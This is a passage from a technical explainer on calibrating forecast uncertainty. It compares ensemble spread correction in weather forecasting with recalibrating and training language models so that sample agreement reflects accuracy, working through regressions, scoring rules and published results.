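The simplest correction, which forecasters have used since the 1970s, fits a straight line that predicts the observed temperature from the ensemble mean. It gives every new forecast the same uncertainty, the typical size of past errors, regardless of the spread. Another method uses the spread but multiplies it by the same factor every day.

Nonhomogeneous Gaussian regression combines the two. It also predicts the temperature from the ensemble mean, but the variance of the forecast now depends on the ensemble:

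forecast variance = c + d × ensemble variance

Forecasters usually choose the coefficients that make the past observations most probable. If v is the forecast variance and e the error of the corrected mean, this amounts to minimising the average of ln v + e²/v over past cases.

Suppose a large ensemble has a variance of 1 °C² on half the days and 3 °C² on the other half, and its squared error averages 5 °C² over all days. The ensemble is too narrow, but the right correction depends on the average squared error on each kind of day.

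| Average squared error on narrow days | On wide days | c | d |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 5 | 5 | 0 |
| 4 | 6 | 3 | 1 |
| 2.5 | 7.5 | 0 | 2.5 |

When d is zero, the spread carries no information about individual cases, and every forecast gets the average past error. In the second row, the spread is informative but leaves out a constant amount of uncertainty, perhaps because local weather adds errors that the ensemble doesn't represent. Multiplying every variance by 2.5 is right only in the third row.

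Kolczynski, Stauffer and colleagues, in *Investigation of the Linear Variance Calibration Using an Idealized Stochastic Ensemble*, report a real fit for low-level winds, with c = 3.007 and d = 0.502. An ensemble variance of 2 becomes about 4, and a variance of 10 becomes about 8. The correction widens the narrowest forecasts and narrows the widest ones, which no single multiplier can do.

A slope d below 1 doesn't prove that the ensemble is faulty. In their simulations, sampling error alone gave a perfect ensemble of 20 members a slope of about 0.7. Forecasters should still use the fitted slope to correct new 20-member forecasts, since those will contain the same sampling error.

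### When the multiplier inflates noise

Jewson, Ambaum and Ziehmann's *Singular vector ensemble forecasting systems and the prediction of flow dependent uncertainty* considers an ensemble whose spread varies from day to day without providing useful information. The best forecast would have the same uncertainty every day. But if the ensemble is also too narrow, correcting it with a multiplier requires a value above 1, which enlarges the useless variation along with the average spread.

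They demonstrated a related problem in a simulated system with two variables, where starting errors can grow in two directions. An ensemble that perturbed both directions predicted the true uncertainty perfectly after scaling. When an ensemble perturbed only the faster-growing direction, which is closer to what ECMWF did, its predictions still had a correlation of about 0.95 with the true uncertainty, but after scaling they varied about 20% too much. When only the slower direction was perturbed, the correlation was close to zero and the excess variation was even larger.

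Adding a constant can correct the average uncertainty and how much it varies, but not its correlation with error. If that correlation is zero, giving the uncertainty a realistic amount of variation is still useless, and a good fit would remove the variation altogether.

How much of the spread is worth keeping depends on the forecast. In *The Assessment and Calibration of Ensemble Seasonal Forecasts* (about 2003), Jewson, Doblas-Reyes and Hagedorn fitted a similar correction to forecasts of equatorial Pacific sea temperature, using standard deviations instead of variances. The forecasts came from ECMWF and Météo-France models rerun for 1958 to 2001, with nine members and four starting dates a year. The ensemble mean was useful up to six months ahead in both models, but the spread was useful for only two months in ECMWF's model and four in Météo-France's. At longer ranges d was indistinguishable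 from zero, so the best estimate of uncertainty came from past errors alone.

Even a d clearly above zero may make little practical difference. Two months ahead, the corrected uncertainty of ECMWF's forecasts had a standard deviation of only 4.9% of its average, which Jewson and colleagues treat as negligible. One month ahead, it was 13.9%. A real signal can also go undetected in a short record. The ECMWF spread's two-month signal was detectable when all 176 forecasts were pooled, but not in the 44 from any one season.

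Post-processing can therefore make spread reliable but less informative. *Assessing the ensemble spread-error relationship* examined forecasts of temperature in the western United States and of the flow of the Brahmaputra River. Post-processing could make the relationship between spread and error as reliable as a perfect ensemble's, but it also removed potential information from the varying spread. We would expect this when d is small, because the corrected spread then matches the errors but is almost the same for every forecast.

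A predictor that is easier to compute may also do as well as the spread. Hopson, Weiss and Webster, in *Verifying the Relationship between Ensemble Forecast Spread and Skill*, tested ECMWF's rainfall forecasts for the Brahmaputra catchment against a statistical model that estimated the error from the amount of rain forecast, without using the spread. When they compared groups with similar spread, the statistical model did slightly better than the ensemble at short range and slightly worse at long range. For language models, answer length is a predictor that is similarly easy to compute.

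### Recalibrating agreement on labelled questions

Because answers are right or wrong, the corresponding correction for a language model has to predict a probability. A developer can sample the model on questions with known answers and fit

log-odds of being right = a + b × log-odds of agreement

Platt scaling corrects the share of samples that agree by fitting a logistic regression that predicts whether an answer is correct from the log-odds of that share. The log-odds of a probability p are ln(p/(1 − p)), which is 0 when p is 0.5. Full agreement would have infinite log-odds, so the developer needs a small adjustment. For example, if k of n samples match, the developer can replace the share k/n with (k + 0.5)/(n + 1).

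Suppose the developer draws ten samples for each of 300 questions. All ten samples agree on 200 of the questions, and six of the ten agree on each of the other 100. The table also shows the prediction for a new question on which eight agree.

| Samples that agree | Adjusted share | Log-odds of agreement | Right answers | Corrected confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 of 10 | 0.95 | 3.04 | 160 of 200 | 80% |
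| 8 of 10 | 0.77 | 1.22 | No labelled questions | 58% |
| 6 of 10 | 0.59 | 0.37 | 45 of 100 | 45% |

There are only two groups, so the line passes through both. The log-odds of 80% and 45% are 1.39 and −0.20, so b = (1.39 + 0.20)/(3.04 − 0.37) ≈ 0.59 and a ≈ −0.42. For eight matching samples, the log-odds of being right are −0.42 + 0.59 × 1.22 ≈ 0.31, which is a probability of 58%.

The coefficient b means much the same as d. If b is near zero, agreement carries no information and every answer gets a confidence close to the model's overall accuracy. If a is 0 and b is 1, the adjusted share needs no correction. A value of b between 0 and 1 pulls high and low shares closer together, while a moves all the log-odds up or down by the same amount.

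Developers can also fit a more flexible curve. Isotonic regression fits a series of steps that never go down, and histogram binning assigns each group of scores its measured accuracy. The choice often makes little difference. In tests on code revision, *Fine-grained Approaches for Confidence Calibration of LLMs in Automated Code Revision* (2026) found that replacing Platt scaling with either alternative changed the calibration error by 0.01 to 0.03.

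A rough correction needs only a small number of labelled examples. Ma, Schell and colleagues (2026), in *From token probabilities to calibrated confidence*, tested five open-weight models on three sets of mathematics questions and found that isotonic regression was often effective with as few as 50 examples. Their confidence scores came from token probabilities, not agreement, and the number of examples needed varied with the difficulty of the questions. Fifty examples can be enough to detect severe overconfidence but are too few to estimate the correction precisely.

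### What recalibration leaves unchanged

When b is above zero, a higher agreement share always gives a higher corrected confidence. The answers therefore keep the same order, and AUROC and the risk-coverage curve don't change. A developer who sends the least certain 20% of answers to a person would send the same answers before and after the correction. Isotonic regression can create ties where accuracy falls as agreement rises. This removes some wrong rankings, but it cannot separate answers that had the same score.

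In the example above, all 200 answers with full agreement get a confidence of 80%, which describes the group accurately but doesn't help anyone find the 40 wrong ones. The problem is serious when most answers show high agreement, as the full GPT-4.1's did in Ding's audit. About half of its high-agreement answers on GPQA were wrong, so even a perfect correction would give them all a confidence of about 50%, without identifying the wrong ones.

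Dey, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *Are You Sure Your LLM Is Sure?*, divide the mean squared error of a confidence score into three parts:

- noise that no available information could predict
- differences between answers that have the same score
- the gap between each score and the accuracy of the answers that have it

Recalibration can reduce only the third part. In their example, every answer has a confidence of 0.9, but only 80% are right, and all the errors come from confusing minutes with hours. The mean squared error is 0.8 × 0.1² + 0.2 × 0.9² = 0.17. Lowering every confidence to 0.8 reduces it to 0.16 and makes the calibration perfect. The remaining 0.16 is all in the second part, and a simple check of the units would eliminate it.

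This extra information has to come from outside the score. When all the sampled answers agree, a second model, a classifier trained on internal activations, or a test that runs the code might still separate some right answers from wrong ones. Dey and colleagues found that richer predictors could improve confidence estimates, but that converting the result back into a function of the original score could lose the improvement. They also found that a lower squared error did not always lead to better decisions about which answers to review.

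### When the questions or the model change

A correction is fitted to one model on one kind of question. According to *When Models Know When They Do Not Know* (2026), calibrated confidence should remain reliable on new data from the same distribution. It may not remain reliable on harder questions, even if right answers and wrong answers each show the same patterns of agreement as before.

In the ten-sample example, all samples agreed on 160 of the 205 right answers (78%) and 40 of the 95 wrong ones (42%). Suppose these percentages stay the same on a harder set where the model is right only half the time. Answers with full agreement would then be right 0.78/(0.78 + 0.42) ≈ 65% of the time, but the old correction would still give them 80% confidence. In this special case, the developer could fix the correction by keeping b and lowering a by 0.77, the difference between the log-odds of the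 old and new accuracy.

Sometimes a correction fitted on one set of problems shifts confidence in the wrong direction on another. When they reasoned step by step, the instruction-tuned models that Nakkiran and colleagues tested were underconfident on grade-school mathematics and overconfident on harder problems. A correction fitted on the easy problems would raise confidence on the harder ones, where it was already too high.

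Ma and colleagues found that corrections for mathematics questions often transferred asymmetrically between datasets and between models. A correction might work when moved from one dataset to another but not in reverse. One possible reason is that an easy dataset has few wrong answers and few low scores, so it provides little information about the scores common on a hard dataset.

Forecasters can refit their corrections as new observations arrive. When they change the forecast model, they can run the new version on past dates, as ECMWF and Météo-France did with their seasonal models. A developer can similarly run a new language model on old labelled questions, although its training data may have included the answers.

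If the new questions have no labels, a developer can try to estimate the accuracy at each score. Dey and colleagues first train a classifier on labelled questions to predict whether an answer is right. They then apply it to unlabelled questions of the new kind and fit the correction to its predictions. The correction can still be accurate when the classifier makes many mistakes, provided they average out among answers with the same score. But if the classifier consistently overestimates how often answers are right, the corrected confidence will be too high, and more unlabelled questions won't help. A developer can detect this only with labels from the new set.

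### Training weather models to have the right spread

Developers of machine-learned weather models can also correct the spread during training. Many early models learned to minimise the mean squared error, and ensembles of them tended to have too little spread, according to Lang, Alexe and colleagues (2024), in *AIFS-CRPS*. Several newer models minimise the continuous ranked probability score instead:

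score = E|x − y| − ½E|x − x′|

Here x and x′ are two independently drawn members, y is the truth, and lower scores are better. The first term rewards members for being close to the truth, and the second rewards them for being far apart.

Suppose the temperature is equally likely to be 8 or 12 °C and the starting data can't show which.

| Members forecast | Average distance from the truth | Average distance between two members | Score | Mean squared error of a member |
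|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always 10 °C | 2 | 0 | 2 | 4 |
| 8 or 12 °C, equally often | 2 | 2 | 1 | 8 |
| 6 or 14 °C, equally often | 4 | 4 | 2 | 20 |

Squared error is lowest when every member forecasts 10 °C, a temperature that never occurs. The ranked probability score is best when the members have the same distribution as the actual temperature, so extra spread improves the score only until the two distributions match.

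During training, developers have to estimate the second term from only a few members per case. Averaging over all pairs, including each member paired with itself, would underestimate the distance between members, so the "fair" version of the score uses only pairs of different members. Lang and colleagues, at ECMWF, point out that if every member but one equals the truth, the remaining member can take any value without changing the fair score. They therefore trained their model on a blend of 95% fair score and 5% ordinary score.

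In *Skillful joint probabilistic weather forecasting from marginals*, Alet, Price and colleagues (2025) trained Google DeepMind's FGN with the fair score, using just two members per training case. FGN consists of four separately trained networks, which represent uncertainty about the model itself, and each network varies its forecasts by randomly perturbing its calculations. In tests on 2023 weather, a 56-member ensemble had spread-skill ratios close to 1 at all lead times. Its ranked probability score was on average 6.5% better than that of GenCast, DeepMind's earlier model.

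ECMWF's model outperformed the physics-based ensemble on most measures but had too much spread outside the tropics for some variables. Lang and colleagues think the starting perturbations are the likely cause. During training, all members started from the same analysis, but in the tests they started from perturbed analyses that ECMWF had designed for its physics-based ensemble, which has larger errors. So a model trained to produce the right spread can still produce the wrong spread when its inputs change.

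### Rewarding right answers for agreeing

A developer can also train a language model so that agreement becomes a better signal of correctness. Yu, Niu and colleagues (2026) propose Calibration with Semantic Reward (CSR) in *Calibrating LLMs with Semantic-level Reward*. Ordinary reinforcement learning on correctness gives every wrong answer a reward of zero, whether or not the wrong answers match each other. CSR adds a second reward that depends on agreement.

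For each training question, the model produces eight samples, and another language model judges which are right and which match in meaning. If m is the fraction of the other seven samples that match a given sample, its reward is

- 1 + λm if it is right
- λ(1 − m) if it is wrong

where λ is the weight of the agreement reward. Suppose the samples for the Launcelot Gobbo question are four Shylocks, three Bassanios and one Jessica, and the reference answer is Shylock. With λ = 1, each Shylock earns 1 + 3/7 ≈ 1.43, each Bassanio earns 1 − 2/7 ≈ 0.71, and Jessica earns 1. Training therefore discourages the repeated wrong answer more than the isolated one.

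The agreement reward doesn't work alone. If one sample is right and the other seven are each wrong in a different way, the right one earns 0 from this reward and each wrong one earns the maximum. When Yu and colleagues trained a Llama model on the agreement reward alone, its accuracy fell to about 3%. In the full method, λ starts at 0.8, so an isolated right answer still earns more than an isolated wrong one, and rises to 1.2 as right answers become more common.

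Yu and colleagues trained three instruction-tuned models with 7 to 8 billion parameters on 10,000 questions from HotpotQA, which require combining several facts. They tested the models on HotpotQA and three other question sets, with 16 samples per question, and computed confidence as exp(−semantic entropy), which is 1 when all the samples agree. The table shows averages over the four sets.

| Model | Training | Calibration error | AUROC |
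|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | No further training | 0.173 | 0.747 |
| | Correctness reward only | 0.186 | 0.767 |
| | CSR | 0.108 | 0.834 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | No further training | 0.259 | 0.788 |
| | Correctness reward only | 0.258 | 0.782 |
| | CSR | 0.111 | 0.868 |
| Mistral-7B | No further training | 0.201 | 0.743 |
| | Correctness reward only | 0.206 | 0.748 |
| | CSR | 0.130 | 0.805 |

CSR improved both calibration and discrimination, which recalibrating a single score cannot do. The improvement only partly carried over to other questions. Calibration error fell by an average of 64% on HotpotQA and 31% on the three datasets the models had not trained on. CSR raised accuracy on HotpotQA by only about 70% as much as training on correctness alone did.

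The AUROCs are probably somewhat too high, for the original models as well as the trained ones. Yu and colleagues counted a question as correct if at least half its samples were right. If no answer reached half the samples, the question counted as wrong even when the most common answer was right. This scoring rule itself links low agreement to error.

The experiments covered only questions with short answers, and the models usually had to answer from memory. When Yu and colleagues gave Qwen the relevant passages, its calibration error on HotpotQA was already 0.075 before training. CSR lowered it only to 0.059, and training on correctness alone lowered it to 0.071.

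### What the two objectives reward

The ranked probability score also works for unordered answers if the distance between two answers is 0 when they match and 1 when they don't. It then equals the chance that a sample is wrong minus half the chance that two samples disagree. If the model gives answer i with probability pᵢ, and that answer is right with probability qᵢ, the expected score is lowest when p = q, and agreement then matches accuracy.

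CSR has a different optimum. If the samples are independent and λ = 1, the average reward is

1 + Σ(2qᵢ − 1)pᵢ²

When the model repeats an answer, the reward rises if that answer is right more than half the time and falls otherwise. In the earlier group of questions, where three answers are right with probabilities 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, only repeating the first raises the reward.

| How the model answers | Ranked probability score (lower is better) | Average CSR reward (higher is better) |
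|---|---|---|
| In proportions of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 | 0.27 | 1.03 |
| Always the first answer | 0.40 | 1.20 |

The ranked probability score favours the calibrated model, while CSR favours complete agreement on an answer that is wrong 40% of the time. If the best answer were right only 40% of the time, always giving it would earn 0.8 under CSR, and scattering over many answers would earn close to 1. CSR therefore pushes the model towards complete agreement when it has a better than even chance of being right, and towards no agreement when it doesn't. This should help to rank questions, but it doesn't by itself make an agreement share of 0.6 mean 60% accuracy. Actual training may stop well short of these extremes, because the calculation leaves out details of the algorithm such as rescaling rewards within each set of eight samples and penalising movement far from the original model.

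Yu and colleagues' results suggest that training and recalibration have different effects. They also fitted a classifier that predicts correctness from the overlap in wording between samples and the probability of each answer. They used it to score only questions it had not been fitted on. The results for Llama, averaged over the four question sets, were as follows.

| Model | Confidence score | Calibration error | AUROC |
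|---|---|---|---|
| Original | Semantic entropy | 0.173 | 0.747 |
| Original | Fitted classifier | 0.029 | 0.750 |
| CSR | Semantic entropy | 0.108 | 0.834 |
| CSR | Fitted classifier | 0.031 | 0.792 |

Fitting a classifier on labelled questions removed most of the original model's calibration error but hardly changed how well it ranked right answers above wrong ones. CSR improved the ranking substantially, but its calibration error was still more than three times the fitted classifier's.
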